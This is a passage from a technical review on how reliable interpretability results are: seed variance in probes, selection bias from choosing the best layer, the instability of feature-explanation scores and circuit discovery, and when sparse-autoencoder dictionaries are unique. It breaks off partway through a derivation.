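*Encoded but Not Decoded* studies sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", in which John is the one leaving. Its benchmark has 48 items. For each score, the researchers train 48 probes, each on 47 items, and test each probe on the item left out. The table shows the number of items classified correctly, calculated from the reported accuracies. The sampling error of an accuracy $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/48}$, which is how much it would typically shift with a fresh set of 48 independent items.

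| Model | Correct answers under each seed | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 45, 45, 43 | 0.924 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 40, 39, 43 | 0.847 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 48, 47, 47 | 0.986 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 39, 40, 40 | 0.826 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 30, 30, 30 | 0.625 | 0.000 | 0.070 |
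| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 29, 23, 30 | 0.569 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 31, 29, 35 | 0.660 | 0.064 | 0.068 |

On the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, the probe scores 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 across three seeds. All three seeds were tested on the same 48 items, so the choice of items cannot have caused the spread, and the probes themselves must have changed. The worst and best seeds differ on at least seven answers, which is 15 percentage points on a test set this small. The spread is close to the sampling error of 0.07, which is roughly what guessing would produce. The mean is also less than one sampling error above 0.5, so there is little evidence here that the probe found anything in this model.

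Llama-3.2-1B Instruct has the most stable result in the table, with 30 correct answers under every seed. Yet the 95% interval from sampling error runs from about 0.49 to 0.76, which includes chance accuracy. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the items form 16 groups of English, Chinese and German translations, and translations of the same sentence are not independent evidence. When the researchers resampled whole groups, their 95% intervals were 0.23 to 0.42 wide.

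The paper concludes that variation in probe training does not explain its main finding, that probes recover more information than the models use in their answers. This is clearly right for the largest gap, where the probe's accuracy is 0.903 and that of the model's own answers is 0.250. The claim that the probe outscores the answers in all seven models is weaker. The main results use one seed, under which the probe on Gemma-4 E4B Base scores 0.604 and the model's answers score 0.562. At the setting with the best average over three seeds, another seed gives the probe 0.479, which is below the score for the answers.

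### Reporting the best layer or the best seed

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the highest score. This inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that chance has raised. The table shows the average highest score among probes that have learned nothing and whose errors are independent.

| Useless probes tried | Average best score, 48 test items | Average best score, 1,000 test items |
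|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

*Encoded but Not Decoded* searches over every layer and five ways of combining the activations of different words, which makes 200 combinations for the 40-layer Qwen3-14B. Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so their errors are correlated and the real inflation is smaller than in the table. Still, 15 independent useless probes would be enough to produce an average best score of about 0.625, the figure for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct.

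The paper acknowledges this "selection optimism" and tries to bound it by also testing the probe on verbs absent from its training examples. That test helps detect probes that have memorised verbs. But it reuses the same 48 items, at layers the researchers had picked for their high scores on those items, so it does not remove the effect of the search.

Picking the best seed has the same effect. For Gemma-4 E4B Base, the best of the three seeds scores 0.625, which is 0.056 above the mean. The two kinds of selection can also combine. One seed for the instruct version scores 0.667 at its own best setting, but 0.646 at the setting with the highest average across all three seeds.

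Which layer scores best can be less stable than the score itself, so a claim about where a model stores some information needs more support than a claim that the information is there. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on OLMo models to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, mean accuracy across all 16 layers reached about 95% after only 4,000 training steps, which leaves little difference between layers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the best layer changed with the probe's seed, so Reblitz-Richardson treats the result as exploratory.

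Claims about when a model learns something have a similar weakness. A harder moral probe, which depends on combinations of words, first succeeded at step 5,000 on average over four seeds. That placed it after a sentiment probe (step 2,000) and before a grammar probe (step 6,000). But the individual seeds ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000, so a single run could have put the moral probe after the grammar probe. Reblitz-Richardson tests whether the probe transfers to new sentence types rather than relying on the order in which the probes succeeded.

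Nested cross-validation avoids the inflation. An inner round of tests picks the layer, and the researcher then scores that layer on examples not used to pick it. *The Confidence Manifold* reports such a check and finds little bias. The ordinary score was 0.005 higher than the nested one for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large. However, the search its appendix describes covers only the number of dimensions to keep, not the layer, and the layer affects the score far more. In one model, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across layers, but only from 0.86 to 0.92 across numbers of dimensions. The inflation is probably still small, because with several hundred questions the sampling error of an AUC near 0.9 is only about 0.01.

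### Moving to new data

*The Confidence Manifold* reports that, within a single dataset, the standard deviation of the AUC across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of the eleven models. The spread of about 0.20 under transfer comes from Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. For six other models, the spread under transfer never exceeded about 0.03.

A probe can fail consistently under transfer, so low variation does not show that it works. On HaluEval, a dataset with differently structured questions, the probe for Llama-1B had an AUC of 0.181 with a standard deviation of 0.001, meaning it reliably ranked wrong answers above right ones.

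Geometry may explain why other probes vary so widely. The direction that separates right from wrong answers in TruthfulQA is nearly perpendicular to the one in HaluEval, with an absolute cosine of only 0.08. When a probe's direction is almost perpendicular to the one it needs, a turn of a few degrees can move its AUC from above 0.5 to below it. A different training split might cause such a turn. The only explanation the paper suggests is a mismatch between dataset and model. Training on several datasets at once raised the average score for Mistral-7B from 0.394 to 0.806.

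Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers are reliable. They scored the probes by the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for the best possible ranking of the answers and 0 for a random one. They retrained one probe, a small network that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with five different seeds. The table gives the mean ratio, with the standard deviation in brackets.

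| Training data | Tested on SciQ | Average over three test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.58 (0.01) |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.31 (0.03) |
| Datasets from a different task | 0.29 (0.10) | 0.22 (0.05) |

For SciQ, a set of science questions, the spread more than triples between the first row and the last. In the last row, averaging over three datasets halves the spread, from 0.10 to 0.05. This is roughly the reduction expected if the datasets varied independently and by similar amounts, which would divide the standard deviation by √3, or about 1.7. The average is a more reliable basis for comparing methods, but someone who uses the probe only on science questions still faces the larger spread.

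The main results in the study come from a single seed, which Stacey and colleagues argue is justified because the averages vary little between seeds. This small variation does support the overall pattern that probes get worse as the test data move further from the training data, but close comparisons between methods are less reliable. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two single-seed scores has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance. Results on single datasets are even less reliable. A probe on the last layer, trained on a different task and tested on SciQ, scored −0.33 with the original seed but averaged −0.02 over five seeds.

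Scores on data like the training set are also a poor guide to which probe design to choose. On such data, averaging the activations over all the words of an answer scored 0.58, and using only the last word scored 0.57. On a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. A researcher who used the first pair of scores to choose a design would be relying on a difference of 0.01, which is well within the noise, and could lose most of the probe's performance on a different task.

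### Retraining the model underneath

A probe can also change because the model has changed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied fifty training runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. The researchers then trained probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and topics.

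Within each model size, the probes' scores followed similar paths across seeds. They began to improve around step 1,000, and most had levelled off by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds. Their evidence shows that the information is about equally easy to decode in each model, but it doesn't establish that the information lies along the same direction. They measured angles only between probes from successive checkpoints of the same run. Comparing directions across separately trained models would first require aligning their hidden units, whose order is arbitrary.

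On multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but models with similar accuracy often got different questions right. Agreement on individual answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in the training loss and drops in accuracy. Someone who had trained just one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier, with no other runs to compare it with.

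Fine-tuning is a way to vary the model that takes less compute than training a new one. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2-2B on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then trained a probe to tell their activations apart. Over three seeds, the AUC on a second dataset averaged 0.996 with a standard deviation of 0.002. Scores this close to 1 have almost no room to vary, so the small deviation is weaker evidence of stability than it would be if the average were 0.8. On paraphrased questions, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.57 under every seed.

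## Instability in feature explanations and circuits

Two common analyses introduce further randomness even when the model and the SAE are fixed. In one, a language model describes what an SAE feature responds to. In the other, researchers look for a circuit, the small part of a model that carries out a particular task. Both analyses depend on a sample of texts, and both usually end with a researcher picking the top entries from a ranked list.

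### Scoring a description of a feature

In automated interpretability, one language model, the explainer, reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict how the feature behaves on a set of test texts. Better predictions earn a higher score. Researchers use these scores to choose features worth studying and to compare SAE designs. To find out how far the scores depend on the procedure, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four of them:

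- Simulation is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, from −1 to 1.
- Detection measures how well the scorer separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Fuzzing is a similar test for individual marked words within a text.
- Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that fit the description.

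The study scored features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied four choices one at a time: the collection of texts (four options), the random draw of ten examples from a feature's 100 strongest (five draws), the explainer (two models) and the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases). The scorer was always the same.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in a score that reflects lasting differences between the items scored, here features:

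$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If lasting differences between features have a variance of 0.03 and rerunning the procedure adds a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. If the features are more similar, with a variance of only 0.0025, and the rerun noise stays the same, the ICC falls to 0.2. A low ICC can therefore mean that the scores are noisy or that the features hardly differ. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are good.

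Top-k overlap compares only the $k$ best features from two runs. It uses the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Van der Ben and colleagues divide the index by $k/(2N-k)$, roughly the value expected by chance with $N$ features, and call the result lift. With 250 features and lists of ten, one shared feature gives a lift of about 2.6, and nine give about 40.

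### What moved the scores

Each cell of the table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

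Simulation and purity scores had essentially no reliability when the random draw changed, and differences in the descriptions were not the cause. In all five draws, the explainer described one Pythia feature in nearly the same words, as responding to algebraic equations, yet the feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. The high ICCs for wording support the same conclusion, because the test texts stayed fixed in that experiment.

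Part of the instability across draws seems to be systematic. The average simulation score in the five draws was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If examples were sampled independently for each of more than 150 features, the differences between draws should nearly average out, and two unrelated models would not show the same pattern. Something in each draw must have affected all the features alike, which could happen if, for example, each seed picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of 100 examples.

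A shift common to all features lowers the ICC without changing the features' ranking. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that removing these shifts would raise the simulation ICC only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Small test sets may explain much of the remaining noise. The published simulation prompt requires one number per text. If each score is computed from 20 texts, as in detection, a correlation near zero would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 from chance alone. The standard deviation of scores across Pythia features within a single draw ranged from 0.21 to 0.35.

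Detection has a different weakness because its scores are coarse. With ten activating and ten other texts, changing one answer moves the score by 0.05, and the standard deviation between Pythia features within a draw was only 0.05 to 0.06. Most features were about one answer apart, so a little noise could change their ranking.

The lists of best features were also unstable. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw usually had none in common with the ten from another (lift 0.82). When the description was paraphrased, about seven of the ten features stayed in the top ten. A list could be unstable even when the ICC was good. For detection on Pythia, the two explainers had an ICC of 0.75, but their lists shared only one feature.

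Average scores can hide this reshuffling. Across the four text collections, the mean simulation score on Pythia stayed between 0.57 and 0.71, while the overlap of the ten best features was below chance (lift 0.68). Mean detection scores varied less, from 0.66 to 0.69. However, the mean simulation score did swing between draws, so a researcher who checked it over several draws would have noticed a problem.

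Low agreement between text collections may reflect real differences in what a feature responds to. A feature that responds to one thing in source code and another in encyclopedia articles should get different descriptions and scores. One Pythia feature seemed to respond to descriptions of products and services in three of the collections, but to disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, where its simulation score was much lower. Low agreement between random draws or paraphrases can't be explained this way, because those choices should not affect the result.

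Van der Ben and colleagues argue that real differences cannot be the whole explanation, because the best features also changed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. They cite a lift of 0.68 for this pair, but their results table gives the same figure for all pairs of collections on Pythia, so it is unclear how much these two disagree on their own. Changing the collection also changes the examples, and comparing two samples from one collection would show how much of the disagreement comes from the examples alone.

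The study also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the text collection for 38% and the SAE architecture for 2%. The architecture's share was at most 3% for every score and model except detection on Apertus, where it was 15%. These percentages exclude differences between features and add up to about 100, so they show only how large the other sources are relative to each other.

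This result is a strong reason not to compare scores across papers. On Pythia, the largest gap in mean simulation score between two architectures was 0.15, compared with 0.64 between two draws. A comparison within one paper is safer if both SAEs go through the same procedure, because a shift that affects both equally cancels out. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check and a reporting checklist for such comparisons.

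Better agreement would not show what the scores measure. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested a rule that ignores the description and relies on how researchers constructed the test items. On 500 features, the rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of item) was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. Other researchers have found that features from untrained models can score almost as well as those from trained ones.

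### From one prompt to a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and feedforward layers, joined by edges that carry information between them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. To measure an edge's causal effect, researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", and on a corrupted one, such as "The books on the table". They then repeat the clean run, but replace that edge's activation with its value from the corrupted run. The effect is the resulting change in the output, which in this example is the model's preference for a singular verb. Researchers average this effect over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

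Méloux and colleagues measured how much results vary at each stage of the analysis. They first computed the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small for each prompt in two tasks. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. Because the effects were exact, this variation is a property of the model.

Calculating the effect of each edge exactly requires separate runs for every edge, so most studies use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. It estimates the effects of all the edges in one calculation, but the slope at one point may not predict the effect of a large change well. With EAP, the standard deviation across prompts often exceeded the mean.

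Averaging reduces this noise, but a cutoff magnifies what remains. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and each effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation as large as its mean. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.10. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge ranks higher 44% of the time. Halving the standard deviations only lowers this to 39%. When the circuit has room for only one of the two edges, a tiny difference in the averages decides which one appears in the published diagram.

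To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG, a refinement that averages the slope over several steps between the corrupted and clean prompts. They bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing 100 new datasets with replacement, and found a circuit for each. The average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. The index was higher with newly generated datasets (0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799).

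The results differ greatly between models and tasks, which the averages do not show. In the table, error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The "names" task is to work out who receives something when one of two people gives it away, and the "years" task is to complete a range of dates with a later year.

| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
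|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to a shift in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise. This is hard to accept as stated, because a new dataset of the same size also brings sampling noise. The Llama circuits for the names task also had very different error rates in the two experiments, so something besides the type of resampling probably differed. A circuit whose output differs from the full model's on 66% of prompts is a poor explanation whether or not it is stable.

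Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the years task, one configuration for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a circuit of ten edges and another gave a circuit of 28. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Their difference in size partly explains the low overlap, since circuits of ten and 28 edges can overlap by at most 0.36. Their error rates were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19, so there was little reason to prefer either on accuracy. On the names task, the circuits from two configurations shared one edge, an overlap of 0.071.

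Some edges recurred across the 330 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for GPT-2 small on the years task while varying the data and several settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from the deeper problem that several circuits may explain a behaviour equally well, however much data there is. Their results are consistent with both problems, and later work suggests that both contribute.

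A better approximation removes some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weight the slope at each step by how far the edge's activation moved during that step, whereas EAP-IG weights all steps equally. The circuits they found from four separate sets of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

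The same study found that rephrasing a prompt can change which circuit the model uses. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. An average over both templates mixes two circuits, so its result depends on the proportion of each template in the dataset. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore reflects how the model works, not just randomness in the analysis, as with features scored on different text collections.

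Circuits with different edges can also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying an earlier word. The prompts were made of common or rare words, and each extraction was repeated three times. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but edges found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most word groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

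Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished between the rules. They recommend repeating an extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for one task in GPT-2 small. Across defensible choices of method, the circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42. But agreement in what the circuits did was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. The results may conflict because Makou and colleagues mainly varied the input words, whereas this study varied the method. Researchers cannot tell from a low Jaccard index whether two circuits work differently, so they have to test each circuit on the other's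 prompts.

### Keeping only the stable components

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build repetition into the discovery method. Their procedure can wrap around any existing algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability $p$.
2. Run the algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat with new random deletions, 1,000 times in their experiments, and count how often each component enters the circuit.
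4. Keep a component if its inclusion probability is above a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if its exclusion probability is above $\tau$, and otherwise abstain.

The counts only estimate these probabilities, so a statistical test must support each decision, with an overall confidence of 99.9%. The final circuit excludes components on which the method abstains.

The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, meaning examples that someone adds, removes or replaces. If there are $r$ edits, a run deletes all the affected examples with probability $p^r$, and its result is then the same as before. The edits can therefore change an inclusion probability by at most $1-p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as

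$$p^r\ge 1.5-\tau$$

For their image models, Anani and colleagues set $p$ to 0.6 and $\tau$ to 0.95. One edit satisfies the condition because 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.55, but two edits do not because $0.6^2 = 0.36$ is below it. The certificate therefore covers a change to one image out of 50.

The paper's theorem states that the edit would not change the decision to keep or exclude a component, but the proof shows this only for the majority decision. A component included in just over 95% of runs could drop to just over 55% after the edit. Most runs would still include it, but the method would now abstain.

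For language tasks, the certificates cover up to 59 edits, but they require a deletion probability of 0.99. With 100 prompts, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none unless the software prevents it. Certifying more edits means that each run depends on less of the data, so the certified number doesn't measure how much evidence supports the circuit.

Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 40 seeds on 100 image classes. The mean overlap between the circuits was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. This measures something different from the much lower 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found, because here the seeds changed only the random deletions, while the images and the trained network stayed the same. With 1,000 runs, an inclusion probability of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.007, so only components very close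 to the threshold should switch between being included and excluded. More runs would raise the overlap but add no new evidence about the network.

A more demanding test was to find the circuits again using different kinds of images, such as objects in unusual settings. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did with theirs, although both kinds varied widely when the new images showed objects outside the network's categories. The certified circuits were also smaller. On ordinary photographs, the best ones used 34% of candidate components and reached 95% accuracy, while those from the uncertified method used 70% and reached 83%.

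Anani and colleagues measured each circuit's accuracy only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. This may be why the circuits were more accurate than the full network, which reached 78%. The comparison shows that the certified components are enough to produce the right answer, but not that they distinguish crocodiles from anything else.

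Abstaining can also exclude components that matter. A component may be unstable because it is irrelevant or because it matters for only some of the images, and the final circuit leaves it out either way. Anani and colleagues warn that readers could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model's behaviour. The certificate also applies to only one network and one choice of algorithm and settings, so it does not address the disagreement that Méloux and colleagues found between configurations.

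*CIRCUS* (2026) addresses that disagreement by counting how often each edge appears across a range of configurations, then sorting the edges into a core, a contingent group and noise. The method gives no guarantee comparable to a certificate, and the frequencies depend on which configurations the researcher includes. An edge that appears in each of ten similar configurations may disappear under an eleventh that differs more.

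## What agreement proves and what disagreement disproves

Any stability threshold depends on an argument with three steps:

1. A real property of a model does not depend on the seed that an analyst happens to choose.
2. A result that changes with the seed therefore does not describe such a property.
3. A result that survives new seeds probably does.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) come close to stating the second step outright in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They write that if two SAEs uncover different candidate mechanisms in the same model, "they surely cannot both be correct".

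The first step is hard to dispute because the model's parameters are fixed before the analysis begins. The other two need extra assumptions. Disagreement between runs disproves a result only if a true result would repeat every time, and agreement supports a result only if a wrong one would usually fail to repeat.

By Bayes' rule, how much a rerun should change our confidence in a result depends on how often true and false results repeat. Suppose a result has an even chance of being true before anyone reruns the analysis. If true results repeat 90% of the time and false ones 10%, a successful rerun raises the probability to 90%. If a flaw shared by both runs makes false results repeat 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%. A failed rerun can also be weak evidence. If true results repeat 25% of the time and false ones 5%, a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 44%.

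### Many descriptions of one subspace

True results can have a low repeat rate when a model stores information in a subspace, such as a plane, and the analysis has to pick individual directions within it. Many sets of directions describe the same plane, just as a map can use north and east as its axes, or north-east and north-west. The analysis may pick a different set with each seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. When they trained TopK SAEs on this data with several seeds, the features learned for the 80 unrelated directions reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true ones. Those learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Even so, their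 directions filled fewer dimensions than the rest, and the subspaces they spanned overlapped between seeds far more than expected by chance.

Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the 25%. The usual cutoff of 0.7 allows 46 degrees to either side, about a quarter of a circle in total. If a second SAE had 20 random directions in the same plane, at least one would fall within that quarter 99.7% of the time. The learned directions must therefore point partly out of the plane, or each SAE must have very few directions in it. Either way, the SAEs recovered the plane only approximately.

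The 20 unstable features were real, since Gerasimov and colleagues had put them in the data. They partly recovered these features by selecting activations in which only one unstable feature was active, subtracting the contributions of the stable features, and sorting the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the SAE's own directions did. This procedure is not a practical remedy, because it requires knowing the number of hidden features in advance. But it shows that features can fail to reappear because of a weakness in the SAE, even when the data contain them.

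GPT-2 has a similar but looser pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills. Across 96 seeds, unstable features filled 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions (59% to 65%), compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main dimensions of the unstable features from one seed also accurately described the unstable features from other seeds. The shared region still has far more dimensions than a plane.

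A second test supports the idea of a shared region. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions alone, then applied it to an SAE trained with another seed. It worked about as well as on the original SAE, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of "unstable". If 10% of features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score only 0.18. The region containing the unstable features is therefore fairly reproducible, although the individual features are not.

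Many of the unstable features seem to concern spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. Different runs may divide the same spelling information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their artificial example shows a mechanism that can produce instability, but does not prove that this mechanism produced every unstable feature in GPT-2.

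### Accurate results that disagree

Spare capacity can also make accurate dictionaries disagree. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data with only 80 true features. The average cosine similarity between the true features and their best matches was 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several learned features can match the same true feature about equally well, so there is no consistent way to choose among them.

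The two averages cover different features. The comparison with the truth uses one match for each of the 80 true features, whereas the comparison between runs uses all 160 learned ones. A feature with a cosine of 0.95 to the truth is about 18 degrees away from it, so two such features from different runs that match the same true feature are at most about 36 degrees apart, a cosine of at least 0.80. The 80 best matches must agree at least this well on average, so the surplus features must lower the overall figure to 0.77. This disagreement rules out claims about every entry in the dictionary, but not necessarily claims about the true features.

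A dictionary that is too small also lowers agreement. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, the learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the true ones, and the PW-MCC was 0.60. On a real model, where the true features are unknown, a low PW-MCC alone is not enough to tell whether the dictionary is too large or too small.

Two runs can find different circuits and both be correct if the model has redundant pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. Each pathway is enough to produce the behaviour, so switching one off may change nothing. More reruns would not resolve the disagreement, but switching off both pathways together could.

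### When a sparse description is unique

Under some conditions, disagreement between dictionaries does prove that at least one is wrong. Signal processing researchers worked out such conditions before SAEs became popular. They assumed that every data point is a sum of a few directions from a hidden dictionary and asked when the data determine that dictionary.

The data do not always do so. Take four directions of length one in three dimensions:

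$$a_1=(1,0,0),\quad a_2=(0,1,0),\quad a_3=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right),\quad a_4=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Both $a_1+a_2$ and $a_3+a_4$ equal (1, 1, 0). Even someone who knew the dictionary could not tell which pair had produced this point.

The spark condition rules out such cases by requiring that two different combinations of at most $k$ features never give the same point. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that if the hidden dictionary meets this condition and the data are varied enough, any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every data point exactly with at most $k$ active features must contain the same directions. Only their order, length and sign can differ. The result holds whatever algorithm found the dictionary.

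The proof is short when $k=1$. Suppose the data contain each hidden direction once. Another dictionary that reproduces the data can use only one feature per data point, so it must have a feature parallel to each hidden direction. These features are all different, because two hidden directions parallel to the same feature would be parallel to each other, which the spark condition forbids. For larger $k$, the proof matches the subspaces spanned by groups of $k$ directions, then shows that the individual directions must match too.

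Song and colleagues apply a later version of the theorem to TopK SAEs. Researchers can check only some of its conditions on a real model.

| Condition | Can researchers check it? |
|---|---|
| At most $k$ features are active | Yes, TopK guarantees it |
| The reconstruction is exact | Yes, and real SAEs fail. The main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues explain 89% of the variance |
| Different combinations give different activations | Partly. It holds if decoding any sparse code and encoding it again returns the same code, which researchers can test on samples |
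| The data are varied enough | No. The proofs use examples of every combination of $k$ features, and with 64 active out of 16,384 there are about $10^{180}$ |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE that fails them may still be stable. In a small test where the dictionary size and sparsity matched the data, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs reached an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features. The example with 20 features in a plane violates the spark condition, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The theorem also doesn't cover oversized dictionaries, because it compares dictionaries of equal size. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for an unknown number of features, identifying the smallest set that fits the data.

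Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version that tolerates some reconstruction error. It requires features to be nearly perpendicular, whether they are active on the same input or on different ones. To measure this, they take a group of features, add up each one's squared cosines with the others, and average the sums. The average was 0.183 for a TopK SAE on Pythia 160M, using groups of 80 features. Random directions in the same space would average about 0.10, so the learned features interfere with each other more than random ones. The theorem also assumes that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, which is again hard to verify.

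A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features, as in the example with four directions. On Pythia 160M, matched features from two TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 features that each SAE activated on the same input were the same (an intersection over union of 0.40). A claim that a particular feature was active when the model gave a particular answer therefore needs to be checked separately.

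### Agreement on a wrong answer

Reruns can agree on a false result. Brown's theorem about R-hat falsely indicating convergence concerns chains that all miss the same region. Even a sampler that explores its target perfectly can give the wrong answer if it estimates a different quantity from the one in the claim.

Cai derives a simple case for the LLC. Suppose that the loss near a checkpoint $w^*$ slopes but does not curve. At a displacement $x$, it differs from the loss at $w^*$ by $g\cdot x$, where $g$ is the slope. With the usual localisation, the sampler draws from

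$$p(x)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta\,g\cdot x-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x\|^2\Big)$$

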